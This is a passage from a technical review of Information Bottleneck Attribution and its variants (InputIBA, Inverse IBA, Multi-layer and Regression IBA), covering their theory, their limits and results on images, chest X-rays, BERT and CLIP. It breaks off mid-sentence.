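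The guarantee also applies only to the kind of noise IBA adds. IBA draws the noise for each activation independently, while neighbouring activations in a real image tend to vary together. The later layers may easily filter out such unnatural noise. A prediction that does not change under this noise might still change if a blurred patch or a different object replaced the region.

These limits matter when people use the maps to decide what is absent from an image. *Information Bottleneck Attribution for Visual Explanations of Diagnosis and Prognosis* (Demir, Irmakci and colleagues, 2021) applies IBA to a classifier that separates lung scans of Covid-19 patients from healthy ones. It repeats the guarantee that regions with a score of zero are unnecessary for the prediction, but leaves out the caveat that the network may still use them when no noise is added.

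Demir and colleagues also want to estimate how severe the disease is, and the severity grades in their data depend on how much of the lung is affected. A map that leaves out a lesion is therefore wrong for this purpose, even if the classifier could recognize the disease without that lesion. Four physicians who examined 30 scans mostly preferred the IBA maps to those of Grad-CAM, an attribution method based on the activations of a network's last convolutional layer. But Demir and colleagues acknowledge that IBA tends to underestimate the relevant region, which they attribute to the way it minimizes information.

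### Comparing bits

Schulz and colleagues argue that measuring attribution in bits puts scores on an absolute scale, so that they can be compared between regions, inputs and models. They knew of no other attribution method whose scores had a unit.

Unlike gradients, IBA scores don't depend on an activation's scale, which makes them a fairer basis for comparing channels with different scales. Suppose someone multiplies an activation by 100 and divides the next layer's weights for it by 100. The network computes exactly the same output, but the gradient for that activation becomes 100 times smaller. The IBA score stays the same because the formula measures the activation in standard deviations. In the library, this fails for activations whose standard deviation is below the minimum of 0.01.

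Comparisons between regions of the same map have the strongest support, since the network, the layer and β are the same. They are still approximate, because IBA counts repeated information several times and some regions may contain more repetition than others.

Comparisons between images are less reliable, even with the same settings. An image with more extreme activations gets a higher total at the same λ. The optimizer also stops after 10 steps, whether or not it has converged, and some images may need more steps than others.

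The number of bits also depends heavily on β, so it means little unless β is given with it. ResNet-50 appears to need five times as much information at β = 0.1/k as at β = 10/k, although its accuracy with fitted masks is above 96% at both settings.

Layers also differ in size, so average and total information loss can rank them differently. At β = 10/k, the Readout Bottleneck has a lower average information loss per activation than masks fitted per image, 0.079 nats against 0.098. But its layer in ResNet-50 has 802,816 activations, twice as many as the layer used for the fitted masks, so its total is higher, at about 63,000 nats per image against 39,000.

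Comparisons between models are the hardest to justify, even though the chosen layers of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 have the same number of activations. Each total is an upper bound, and how far it lies above the true information depends on how strongly the activations are correlated, which may differ between the two networks. A network with a bound of 5 bits may therefore use less information than one with a bound of 3 bits. Schulz and colleagues do not report how loose the bound is for either network.

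Their experiments don't test the absolute scale either. Two of the tests use only the order of the scores within an image. A third correlates the scores with changes in the network's output, one image at a time, and a fourth rescales every map to run from 0 to 1. Doubling every score would leave all four results unchanged. If the reported 2.500 comes from a mistake in the formula, these tests could not have detected it.

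## How can the scores be computed at the input instead of in a hidden layer?

IBA computes its map on the coarse grid of a hidden layer and then enlarges it, so moving the bottleneck closer to the image should give a sharper map. VGG-16's first convolution, conv1_1, has one position for each pixel, and each of its activations depends on only a 3 by 3 patch of pixels.

Zhang and colleagues tested IBA at different layers of VGG-16 on a photograph of a broom and a trash can. At conv4_1, the usual layer, the map marks the broom but also assigns information to the trash can and to areas around it. As the bottleneck moves towards conv1_1, the information spreads evenly over the picture and the broom fades, even though only these earlier layers have enough resolution to outline it.

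Zhang and colleagues trace the two failures to different approximations. In deep layers, combining the channels and enlarging the grid gives only a rough idea of which pixels mattered. *InputIBA*, the project page for their method, says these steps cause the blur and the trash can's score. *AttributionLab* (2023), a test of attribution methods in controlled settings, also describes IBA's maps as smooth and approximate by design. In early layers, the Gaussian distribution Q that IBA uses as its reference fits the activations less well, so IBA overestimates the information and, according to Zhang and colleagues, removes too much.

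The overestimate is plausible because IBA treats all 3.2 million activations of conv1_1 as independent, although they come from only 150,528 colour values in the image. That is about 21 activations per value, compared with fewer than 3 at conv4_1. It is less clear that the overestimate erases the broom. If β shrinks as the layer grows, as it does for Schulz and colleagues, having more activations doesn't increase the total penalty. Another possible cause is that later layers can average out independent noise over many similar activations. A weak signal everywhere may then be enough for the prediction, which would also explain why the information spreads so evenly. The broom is a single example, and Zhang and colleagues don't measure the overestimate at any layer.

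### Fitting three masks in a row

InputIBA uses a deep layer to identify what matters and then searches for the corresponding pixels. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that masking the input was already established, as in Extremal Perturbations, but claim that using deep features to find the mask is new.

The first stage is ordinary IBA at conv4_1, with its usual settings. It produces a noisy version of the layer, Z*, in which the activations that the prediction depends on are mostly intact. InputIBA uses Z* as the target for the next stage instead of turning it into a map.

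The second stage looks for noise on the image that would produce Z* at conv4_1. It mixes the image x with noise,

Z_G = λ_G x + (1 − λ_G)ε_G

and passes the result through the network as far as conv4_1. There the distribution of the activations should match that of Z*. The optimizer can adjust the mask λ_G as well as the mean and standard deviation of the noise. It also varies the image slightly, because the explanation is meant to hold for close neighbours of the image too.

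KL divergence is unsuitable for comparing these two distributions. The distribution of noise after several layers has no known formula, so the method can only draw samples from it. An exact match is also impossible, because the noise in Z* varies independently in about 400,000 activations, while noise on the image varies in only 150,528 values. The activations produced by the image noise therefore occupy a vanishingly small part of the space that Z* fills, and the KL divergence of Z* from their distribution is infinite however close the two distributions are.

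Zhang and colleagues instead use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. It stays finite and shrinks as the distributions approach each other.

A generative adversarial scheme estimates this distance. A small second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish samples of Z* from activations that the masked image produces, while the optimizer adjusts the mask and the noise to make the two harder to tell apart. The discriminator has three convolutional and two fully connected layers and learns from 200 samples of Z*. Training takes 20 passes with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and the discriminator gets one update for every five updates of the mask. Wasserstein schemes usually do the reverse and update the discriminator more often, because the quality of the distance estimate depends on the discriminator.

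Even a perfect match would not determine λ_G, at least if every pixel has its own noise parameters. Suppose a pixel has the value 1 and should reach the network with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A mask of 0.5 achieves this with noise of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a mask of 0 achieves it with noise of mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. The network receives the same distribution in both cases, although the first mask admits half of the pixel and the second admits none of it. Only the slight variations of the image can distinguish the two solutions, so λ_G probably depends in part on where the optimizer starts.

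The third stage fits the final mask, Λ, to the image. The loss again consists of the cross-entropy and an information penalty, but β is now 20 and the fitting takes 60 steps. In the penalty, Zhang and colleagues compare the noisy pixel with a reference built from Z_G instead of a fixed Gaussian, so λ_G acts as prior knowledge about which pixels should pass.

### What the prior does to the penalty

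For one colour value, let z again be its distance from its mean in standard deviations. The penalty in nats is

ln[(1 − λ_GΛ)/(1 − Λ)] + (1 − Λ)²/[2(1 − λ_GΛ)²] + z²(Λ − λ_GΛ)²/[2(1 − λ_GΛ)²] − ½

When λ_G is 0, the expression reduces to IBA's formula, with Λ in place of λ. When λ_G is 1, the first term is ln 1, the next is ½, the one with z vanishes, and the total is zero whatever Λ is. For values in between, the penalty equals IBA's penalty for a smaller mask,

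Λ(1 − λ_G)/(1 − λ_GΛ)

The table gives the penalty in bits for a value one standard deviation from its mean.

| Final mask Λ | λ_G = 0 | λ_G = 0.5 | λ_G = 0.9 | λ_G = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 3.19 | 2.24 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 6.63 | 5.63 | 3.33 | 0 |

There is therefore no penalty for keeping a pixel that the second stage admits in full, and the third stage removes it only if replacing it with noise makes the class more probable. If the second stage wrongly admits the trash can, the penalty can't remove it. Keeping a pixel that the second stage rejected incurs the full penalty, so the final mask tends to follow λ_G except where the prediction requires something else.

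IBA's information loss, averaged over images, is an upper bound on mutual information because its reference Q is the same for every image. The proof of this bound doesn't cover InputIBA, whose reference contains the image through the term λ_GΛx in its mean. If λ_G is 1 everywhere and Λ is 0.99, for example, the network receives a nearly perfect copy of the photograph, but the information loss is zero. InputIBA's average loss over images can therefore be far below the true mutual information.

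A score of zero loses its guarantee for the same reason. In IBA, a zero means that noise has replaced the activation. Here it can also mean that the second stage let the pixel through and the network depends on it. One could coherently read the penalty as the information a pixel passes beyond what the prior already allowed, but Zhang and colleagues present it as the mutual information between the image and its noisy version.

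The derivation of the reference also has a gap. Substituting Z_G into the final mixture gives two noise terms, ε_G from the second stage and ε from the third. The formula treats them as the same random draw, with the mean and standard deviation of the input, and omits the parameters that the second stage learned for its noise. With two independent draws, the variance would be smaller. At λ_G = 0 and Λ = 0.5, it would be half of what the formula assumes, and the penalty would no longer reduce to IBA's.

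Zhang and colleagues point out that their calculation treats all pixels as independent, and that a better approximation would avoid this. The assumption is poor at the input because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually alike.

The map that InputIBA produces, such as the one of the broom, shows the mask Λ* rather than bits. Zhang and colleagues name this mask as the method's result. A value of 0.8 means the noisy pixel is 80% original value and 20% noise. A map of the penalty would be of little use, because pixels that the second stage admitted in full would score zero and look irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues also describe the ordinary IBA map as an average of λ over channels, although Schulz and colleagues compute it by summing the information over channels.

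To get scores in bits at the input, one could put Λ* into IBA's formula, which uses a fixed reference. The result would be an upper bound on average, but a loose one. At Λ = 0.999, a colour value one standard deviation from its mean would score almost 10 bits, although an ordinary image file stores it in 8.

Lowering the cross-entropy, the other half of the loss, raises a lower bound on the information that the noisy input keeps about the class, as Alemi and colleagues showed. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for one image and its close neighbours, minimizing the cross-entropy maximizes the information itself, assuming that all these neighbours have the same label. But if the label never varies, there is no uncertainty about it to reduce, so the mutual information is zero for every mask. Every mask then maximizes it, including one that replaces the whole image with noise, so the theorem gives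 no reason to prefer one mask to another. Minimizing the cross-entropy is still sensible without the theorem, because it keeps the class probable.

### Cost and dependence on the weights

InputIBA takes 24 seconds to process one image of 224 by 224 pixels with VGG-16 on an Nvidia RTX 3090, a graphics card released in 2020. At that speed, 1,000 images take almost seven hours. Zhang and colleagues name two limitations, the extra optimization and the complexity of the whole procedure. They think the complexity may put people off using the method, so their code includes a simple interface. They also argue that speed doesn't matter in many applications.

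Computing the scores at the input also requires choosing more settings. Zhang and colleagues show maps that change with β, the number of steps in the last stage and the length of the adversarial training. If five more passes of the discriminator change an explanation, it is hard to interpret without a rule for when to stop.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated a test from Schulz and colleagues, in which VGG-16's weights are progressively replaced with random ones, from the final layer towards the image. After each replacement, they made a new map and compared it with the original using an index of structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. The average similarity over 1,000 images fell rapidly to around 0. Some older methods fail this test. For example, Guided Backpropagation, which alters the rule for sending gradients back through the network, gives much the same map for a trained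 network as for a random one.

The result rules out that kind of failure, but it doesn't show that the maps are correct. A fall to 0 should also be compared with the similarity between two maps from the intact network. Those maps will differ somewhat because the sampled noise and the adversarial training vary from run to run, and fine detail lowers a similarity index more easily than a blurred shape does. The informative number is how far the similarity falls below that baseline when the weights are random.

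### A network that reads text

Moving the bottleneck to the input also removes the need for positions in the hidden layer to match positions in the input. Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this with an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text one word at a time and updates an internal state after each word. Although the layer has one position per word, the state after the twentieth word can contain information about all twenty, so a high score at that position doesn't mean that the twentieth word mattered.

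They trained a four-layer LSTM on IMDB, a collection of 50,000 film reviews, to tell positive reviews from negative. For InputIBA, they inserted the first bottleneck after the last LSTM layer and the final one at the embeddings, the vectors that represent the words at the network's input. They used a small recurrent network as the discriminator because the data were sequences.

One example is a review that opens by calling a film "easily and clearly the best" and then praises its cameos, script and songs. IBA in the hidden layer gave high scores to almost every word. InputIBA was more selective and picked out words that bear on the verdict. Two established methods, LIME and Integrated Gradients, did the same. LIME fits a simple model to the network's responses to altered inputs, and Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

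Zhang and colleagues also masked random sets of words and measured how well the scores of the masked words correlated with the change in the output. InputIBA had the highest correlation when fewer than half of the words were masked, and LIME also did well. Removing words in order of their scores gave results consistent with this. These tests support InputIBA's advantage on text, in addition to the one review that looks right.

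The explanation for IBA's failure is less certain. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the lack of correspondence between hidden positions and words, which is a problem for any recurrent network, but a low learning rate could also explain it. They report a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the hidden bottleneck, compared with 1 in the image experiments. If they used Adam and started α at 5 as before, 1,000 steps would lower α by only about 0.05 and leave λ above 0.99. The mask would then keep nearly everything and highlight every word, whatever the network.

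The figure may be a misprint, because it equals the learning rate of the adversarial stage for images. If it is correct, the target for InputIBA's second stage was almost free of noise too, and the first stage contributed little to the selective map.

The project page describes InputIBA as a general framework for explaining neural networks, but the method needs access to the gradients and a hidden layer that suits IBA, as well as a discriminator designed for the type of data. The input must also consist of numbers that can be mixed with noise, which is why the text version scores embeddings.

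### Reuse on blood cells, and related methods

*Pixel-Level Explanation of Multiple Instance Learning Models in Biomedical Single Cell Images* (Sadafi, Adonkina and colleagues, 2023) applies InputIBA to a classifier that predicts a patient's leukaemia subtype from the full set of white blood cells photographed from one sample. The aim was to find which parts of each cell the classifier relied on. The paper compares InputIBA with IBA, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer.

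Sadafi and colleagues trained a separate adversarial network for every cell, and one of their two datasets has at least 150 cells per patient. At 24 seconds per cell, each patient in that dataset would take at least an hour, though the time per cell may differ because their network isn't VGG-16.

They also didn't follow the advice to fit the first bottleneck in the deepest layer. They tried every convolutional layer in the part of the network that processes single cells and chose the third, which gave the best signal. This conflicts with the argument that the Gaussian approximation improves with depth, or at least suggests that the accuracy of the approximation doesn't determine which layer works best.

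The maps were less tidy than those for ImageNet. In one dataset, InputIBA's scores concentrated on the white blood cell in the centre but were sometimes scattered over the whole image. When Sadafi and colleagues inserted or deleted pixels in the order of their scores, InputIBA and layer-wise relevance propagation did best on one dataset and Grad-CAM on the other. They concluded that no method was best throughout. They also mention a study of skin lesions that used InputIBA.

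Two related methods each use one half of the idea. InfoGating, the method in *Ignorance is Bliss* (2023), learns how much noise can be added to the input before performance on a task suffers. It is meant to make control systems robust to irrelevant detail, not to explain single predictions. *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (2025) resembles InputIBA's second stage. It looks for a mask of zeros and ones on the image that preserves both the prediction and the original image's activations in several hidden layers, so it doesn't need to run IBA first.

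Two later versions of IBA still add noise to hidden layers. *Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences* (2025) adds it to intermediate feature maps, and *TIB* (2026) places a bottleneck in the ninth layer of each of CLIP's two encoders.

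## Does the method find all the evidence or only enough for the prediction?

IBA looks for evidence that is sufficient for the prediction, so it can leave out other evidence that the network also used. In a photograph of two dogs, one dog may be enough for the label. Replacing the other with noise then lowers the information penalty and barely changes the cross-entropy. Similarly, if an X-ray shows signs of pneumonia in both lungs, one lung may be enough for the diagnosis, so the other may score near zero.

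Keeping the second dog can lower the cross-entropy only a little if the first has already brought it close to zero, its minimum. If one dog alone gives the class a probability of 0.95, the cross-entropy is about 0.05 nats, and the second dog can lower it by no more than that. At β = 10/k, a drop of 0.05 nats offsets the penalty on about 2,000 nats of information, or 5% of the average total for an image. Keeping much of the second dog would probably add more information than that, which would raise the total loss.

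The mask doesn't have to remove the second dog completely. Suppose two activations carry the same value, one standard deviation above the mean, and the later layers make the best possible use of both. Keeping only one, at λ = 0.5, adds 0.64 bits to the penalty. Getting an equally clear combined signal from both requires a λ of about 0.41 in each and adds 0.84 bits in total, so the penalty is lower for a single copy. With much stronger noise, the two penalties are nearly equal, and both dogs may stay faintly visible.

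Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that several objects of the same class give the network redundant information, and that IBA may discard some of it. They add that maps can vary slightly between runs even with only one object. If an image contains two dogs that support the prediction equally well, the maps could vary more, since chance may decide which dog the mask keeps. Repeating the optimization with several random seeds would reveal this variation. An average of the resulting maps might show both dogs, but it wouldn't correspond to any mask the optimizer had tested on the network.

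*Rethinking Feature Attribution for Neural Network Explanation* (Khakzar, 2023) includes a controlled test with two features that are each enough for the output, and there too IBA tended to favour one. Methods that remove one feature at a time fail differently, giving neither feature any importance because the remaining one is still enough for the output.

### Evidence against the class

When IBA removes evidence against the class, the network becomes more confident than it was on the original image. Schulz and colleagues report that the probability of the class is usually close to 1 after the optimization, "indicating that only negative evidence was removed". But "only" is too strong. As they acknowledge later in the paper, the probability would also be close to 1 if the mask had removed redundant evidence for the class, such as a second dog.

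Whether this is a flaw depends on what the map is meant to explain. If it is meant to show what supports a class, the extra confidence does no harm. *AttributionLab* describes IBA as a method designed to show only positive contributions and therefore unable to show features that count against the class.

But readers might also expect a map to explain the prediction the network actually made. Suppose a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 and "cat" 0.4 for a photograph of both animals, and replacing the cat with noise raises "dog" to 0.99. The IBA map explains why the network could be confident in "dog", but it leaves out the cat, which made the network unsure. Explaining the possible confidence and explaining the actual prediction are nearly the same when the prediction is confident and correct, but IBA does only the former when it is uncertain or wrong. Fitted noise corrects most of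 ResNet-50's errors, and for those images the map explains a label that the network didn't choose.

The map could reflect the original prediction more closely if the loss compared the output with the original probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 instead of the label "dog". The cross-entropy would then be 0.67 nats with both animals visible and 1.85 with the cat replaced, so minimizing the loss would favor keeping the cat. The map would show both animals but not indicate which one supports "dog".

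### Inverse IBA

Khakzar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features*, wanted maps that show every sign of a disease on a chest X-ray. They drew on a distinction from *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. In a preservation game, the mask keeps the smallest part of an image that preserves the score of the class. In a deletion game, it removes the smallest part whose loss makes the score drop sharply. IBA plays the preservation game, and Inverse IBA turns it into a deletion game:

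Z_inv = λε + (1 − λ)R

L_inv = β · L_I − L_CE(Z_inv)

The version that the later layers receive swaps the roles of λ, so λ = 1 now replaces an activation with noise. The minus sign makes the optimizer raise the cross-entropy instead of lowering it, which destroys the prediction. The information penalty is unchanged and still pushes λ towards 0, so the mask marks only activations whose removal hurts the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty. Khakzar and colleagues explain that both changes are necessary. With the minus sign alone, both terms would push λ to 0 and the map would be empty.

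A small example shows how the two objectives differ. Suppose a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.99 if at least one of two dogs is visible and 0.10 if neither is. Marking a dog with λ = 1 adds 0.1 to the penalty. Suppose another network gives "bicycle" a probability of 0.99 if both wheels are visible and 0.10 otherwise. The table shows the loss for each mask, and the optimizer minimizes the loss in each column.

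| Parts marked | IBA, dogs | Inverse IBA, dogs | IBA, wheels | Inverse IBA, wheels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | −0.01 | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| One | 0.11 | 0.09 | 2.40 | −2.20 |
| Both | 0.21 | −2.10 | 0.21 | −2.10 |

IBA marks only one of the two dogs, because marking the second would increase the penalty without helping the prediction. Inverse IBA marks both, because the network recognizes a dog until both are removed. With the wheels, IBA marks both but Inverse IBA marks only one, because removing one is enough to destroy the prediction.

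Khakzar and colleagues' claim that Inverse IBA identifies any predictive feature is therefore too general. It holds for parts that can replace each other, but not always for parts that the network needs together. Experiments with pixel masks are consistent with this. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that the deletion game generally marks less of the image than the preservation game, because destroying the evidence for a class takes fewer pixels than maintaining it.

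The wheels are an extreme case, since removing the second one has no further effect. If removing it lowered the probability from 0.10 to 0.08, the cross-entropy would rise by 0.22, which is more than the penalty of 0.1, and Inverse IBA would mark that wheel too. The cross-entropy that Inverse IBA maximizes has no upper limit, whereas the cross-entropy that IBA minimizes can't fall below zero. Lowering the probability from 0.10 to 0.01 raises the cross-entropy as much as lowering it from 1 to 0.10. This helps the method find weak evidence, but it also favors noise that pushes the network towards another class after the original prediction has collapsed.

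With Inverse IBA, a score of zero also no longer guarantees that the network can make the prediction without that part. It means only that the part remained intact and did not preserve the prediction. The unmarked wheel scores zero even though the network can't recognize the bicycle without it.

The bit values also no longer measure the information that reaches the later layers. The penalty is still calculated as if λ were the share of the activation kept, but λ is now the share replaced by noise. At λ = 0.9, an activation one standard deviation from its mean scores 3.19 bits, although the later layers receive only 10% of it and 90% noise. The map still leaves out evidence against the class, because removing that evidence would make the prediction stronger.

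### Combining maps from several layers

Signs of disease on an X-ray can be small, so Khakzar and colleagues also wanted sharper maps. Multi-layer IBA combines the finer maps of early layers with the more reliable maps of deep ones. It fits an ordinary IBA mask at each of several layers, turns each map into a binary one by applying a threshold, and keeps only the area that all of them mark:

T(IBA_L1) ∩ T(IBA_L2) ∩ … ∩ T(IBA_LL)

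Here T is the threshold and L1 to LL are the layers. Each layer uses the same objective as in the original method. Each point is either marked or unmarked, so the result no longer has a score in bits. Someone also has to choose the threshold.

The intersection also may not be sufficient for the prediction, even if each mask is. If the mask in an early layer keeps the left dog and the mask in a deep layer keeps the right one, the combined map is empty. Khakzar calls the approach a trick that seems to work in practice but has less theoretical support than InputIBA.

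### Results on chest X-rays

Khakzar and colleagues tested these methods on DenseNet-121, a 121-layer convolutional network, using two collections of X-rays. In NIH ChestX-ray8, experts drew boxes around signs of eight diseases, such as an enlarged heart or a mass. BrixIA divides the lungs into six regions and grades the severity of disease in each from 0 to 3. For BrixIA, the researchers trained a classifier with three outputs, which detect whether an X-ray contains a region with a severity of 0 or 1, one with a severity of 2, and one with a severity of 3. They put the bottleneck after the network's third dense block, except in Multi-layer IBA, where they put one after each of the first three blocks.

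The table shows how well the maps agree with the experts' boxes or with the graded regions, measured by intersection over union. This is the area the map and the annotation share divided by the total area they cover, counting the overlap once. A perfect match scores 1.

| Method | NIH, all diseases | BrixIA, severity 0 or 1 | BrixIA, severity 2 | BrixIA, severity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.077 | 0.110 | 0.000 | 0.011 |
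| Integrated Gradients | 0.076 | 0.176 | 0.130 | 0.140 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradients | 0.114 | 0.040 | 0.019 | 0.052 |
| IBA | 0.114 | 0.145 | 0.130 | 0.222 |
| Inverse IBA | 0.088 | 0.194 | 0.245 | 0.243 |
| Multi-layer IBA | 0.189 | 0.171 | 0.257 | 0.257 |

On BrixIA, Inverse IBA agrees with the annotations better than IBA does for all three outputs, as one would expect if regions with the same grade can replace each other. In an example with several regions of severity 3, IBA marked two, while Inverse IBA marked them all. Inverse IBA also marked a region of severity 1, which either helped the network detect severe disease or was marked by mistake.

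On NIH, Inverse IBA does worse than IBA, and IBA does no better than plain gradients. Multi-layer IBA has the best result on NIH and on two of the three BrixIA outputs. In one X-ray of an enlarged heart, IBA highlighted a whole region, while Multi-layer IBA marked only its corners. Khakzar and colleagues conclude that the network used these corners.

All of these values are low, and they depend on the threshold that turns each map into a marked area. The choice of threshold may have had a large effect, because layer-wise relevance propagation has an overlap of 0.0 with every group of BrixIA regions even though each region covers about a third of a lung. The annotations also show where doctors find disease, and the network may have used other parts of the image.

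In a deletion test, Khakzar and colleagues removed equally large areas from an NIH image. The output changed more when they removed the area marked by Inverse IBA than when they removed the one marked by IBA. They report that a deletion experiment across the dataset confirmed this. The result supports the idea that IBA misses some of the evidence, although a deletion test naturally favours Inverse IBA because it optimizes for deletion.

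Khakzar and colleagues also used Inverse IBA to compare two NIH classifiers, one trained with a loss that gives more weight to images in which a disease is present. The two were almost equally accurate, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.790 without the weighting and 0.788 with it. But the average overlap between the maps and the experts' boxes rose from 0.024 to 0.065 with the weighting, which suggests that the classifiers relied on different parts of the X-rays. Both overlaps are below the 0.088 that Inverse IBA reaches in the comparison of methods, and the paper doesn't explain why.

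### Severity scores

IBA's cross-entropy requires classes, so it doesn't suit a network that predicts a number. Khakzar and colleagues trained such a network to predict the total severity of a BrixIA X-ray, from 0 to 18, and developed Regression IBA to explain it. The method keeps the information penalty and replaces the cross-entropy with one of three losses. In the formulas, Φ(Z) is the total that the network predicts with noise and Φ(X) the total without it:

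- The squared error, (Φ(Z) − y)², compares the noisy prediction with the correct total y. When y is small, the map shows regions with little disease, because they support a low prediction.
- Regression maximization uses Φ(Z)² and favours regions that raise the total. The paper prints it as a loss, but minimizing it would push the prediction towards zero, so the optimizer presumably has to maximize it.
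- The deviation loss, (Φ(Z) − Φ(X))², keeps the prediction close to the original one. The paper prints X in place of Φ(X), but its description makes the meaning clear.

The deviation loss avoids the problem of the overconfident classifier. If the network originally predicts 9, the loss penalizes noise that raises the prediction to 12 as much as noise that lowers it to 6. The map therefore explains the total the network predicted, even if that total is wrong.

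To test the maps, Khakzar and colleagues gave each pixel the severity grade of its region and calculated the correlation between these grades and the attribution scores. The correlation was 0.4766 for both the squared error and regression maximization. A third result, 0.4404, is also labeled as squared error in the paper but is presumably for the deviation loss. Random maps had a correlation of 0.0004. Khakzar and colleagues conclude that the network learned each region's severity although it was trained only on totals.

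However, random maps are a weak comparison. If pixels outside the lungs count as zero, a map that marked both lungs evenly would also correlate with the grades. Comparing severe and mild regions within the lungs would test the conclusion more directly.

When the network adds up the severity of diseased regions, one region can't replace another, so the optimization favors keeping both. But the noise has the same mean as each activation it replaces, so replacing a region of average severity may have little effect on the later layers. Such a region can score near zero even though it adds points to the total.

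## How does it work on transformers and on models that pair images with text?

IBA can add noise to a transformer's hidden layers with the same formula as in a convolutional network, but the scores are harder to relate to the input. A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words in a text and square patches in an image. Every layer has one vector for each token. In each layer, attention first lets each vector take in information from the vectors of other tokens, and then a small network processes each vector separately.

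### Scoring the words of a text

Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, applied IBA to a 12-layer version of BERT, a language model from 2018. They fine-tuned it on four datasets. IMDB contains the film reviews that Zhang and colleagues also used, and AG News contains news articles to sort by topic. MNLI and RTE contain pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether one follows from the other.

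The method hardly changes on transformers. Jiang and colleagues add the noise after one layer, usually the ninth, and fit a separate mask to each text, using the same number of steps, number of noisy copies and learning rate as Schulz and colleagues. They then sum the information loss over all the numbers in a token's vector to get one score per token, still in units of information.

To test the scores, they removed the highest-scoring tokens from the text and measured how much the probability of the class fell in BERT without the bottleneck. The table shows the drop after they removed the top 11% of tokens. MNLI has two test sets, one with the same genres of text as the training data and one with different genres.

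| Dataset | IBA | Integrated Gradients | LIME | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.229 | 0.090 | 0.038 | 0.011 |
| MNLI, same genres | 0.374 | 0.226 | 0.244 | 0.106 |
| MNLI, other genres | 0.367 | 0.233 | 0.260 | 0.106 |
| AG News | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| RTE | 0.059 | 0.043 | 0.014 | 0.012 |

IBA clearly leads on IMDB and MNLI. On RTE, which has only 277 test examples, its lead over Integrated Gradients is small enough to be due to chance. On AG News it scores below both competitors, contrary to the claim in the abstract that it outperforms them on four datasets. No method does well on AG News, perhaps because a news article contains many words that reveal its topic.

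Jiang and colleagues ran this comparison themselves and gave the competing methods little computation. Because memory was limited, they gave LIME only 100 altered copies of each text. A typical IMDB review has more than 100 words, so LIME had more words to score than copies to learn from. That may be why it did poorly on IMDB but beat Integrated Gradients on MNLI, where the texts are much shorter. Integrated Gradients used 10 steps and took about 2 hours for 25,000 texts, while IBA took about 10 hours. In 10 hours, Integrated Gradients could have used roughly 50 steps.

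Jiang and colleagues also repeated the test on 1,000 IMDB reviews with the bottleneck after each of the 12 layers. Layers 8 and 9 gave the best scores, followed by layer 1, and otherwise the scores got worse with depth. They suggest that the vectors in layer 1 still represent separate words, while layers 8 and 9 encode the most important information for the prediction. They cite earlier research in which stopping BERT at layer 8 or 9 reduced accuracy only slightly. But the data processing inequality implies that layer 9 can't contain more information about the text than layer 1. It may just hold the relevant part in a form that is easier to separate from the rest.

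The choice of β matters too. At 10⁻⁶ or below, the scores do about as well in the test as the activations themselves would if used as scores. This may be because λ is then nearly the same everywhere. Under IBA's formula, the scores would then differ only because some activations are more unusual than others, so they would reveal little about the prediction.

### When attention mixes the tokens

In VGG-16, a position in the hidden layer depends on a limited window of pixels, whereas a single attention step in a transformer can bring in information from the whole input. Attention is the only way for the patches in a vision transformer to exchange information (Murphy, 2026, *From independent patches to coordinated attention*).

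This weakens the link between a position and its token. Suppose BERT predicts that two sentences contradict each other because one contains "never". After nine layers, the vector at the position of "never" may include information about neighbouring words, and the vectors of other words may include information about "never". A score of zero at that position would show that the prediction doesn't depend on that vector, but it could still depend on the word. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar problem in their LSTM, so they moved the bottleneck to its input.

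The problem is clearest at the end of BERT, where the classifier uses only the vector of a marker that precedes the text. If the bottleneck comes after layer 12, all the useful information is already in the marker's vector. The optimizer can then replace every word's vector with noise without affecting the prediction, so the words' scores don't show which words mattered. This fits the poor results that Jiang and colleagues got from the last layers.

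Some of the link between each position and its word survives attention, because each step adds its result to the existing vector instead of replacing it. In the IMDB test, Jiang and colleagues removed words from the text itself, and the words that IBA selected at layer 9 mattered about 20 times as much as random ones. So the positions must still correspond to their words well enough for IBA to find many of the important ones.

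One could also train a transformer to mix its tokens less. Murphy trained small vision transformers on 100 ImageNet classes, with a bottleneck on the output of each of their 36 attention heads, the units that perform attention in parallel. Accuracy was 69.2% without any attention and 78.2% for an unmodified transformer. Letting through an average of about 1 nat of information for every ten patches was enough to gain 1 to 2 percentage points over no attention. Murphy argues that adding a bottleneck only after training raises concerns about faithfulness, because the network then runs under conditions it was never optimized for. Training with the bottleneck avoids this, but it requires a new network, so it can't explain one that people already use.

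*Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers* (2025) presents CoIBA, which combines bottlenecks over several layers of a vision transformer rather than relying on one.

### A caption instead of a class label

OpenAI released CLIP in 2021 after training it on 400 million images with accompanying text. One encoder turns an image into a vector called an embedding, and another does the same for a text. The cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, measures how well the image and the text match. IBA's cross-entropy needs a class label, which CLIP doesn't require.

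Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*, replaced the label with the embedding of the paired text or image. Their method, M2IB, explains the image by adding noise to a layer of the image encoder and maximizing

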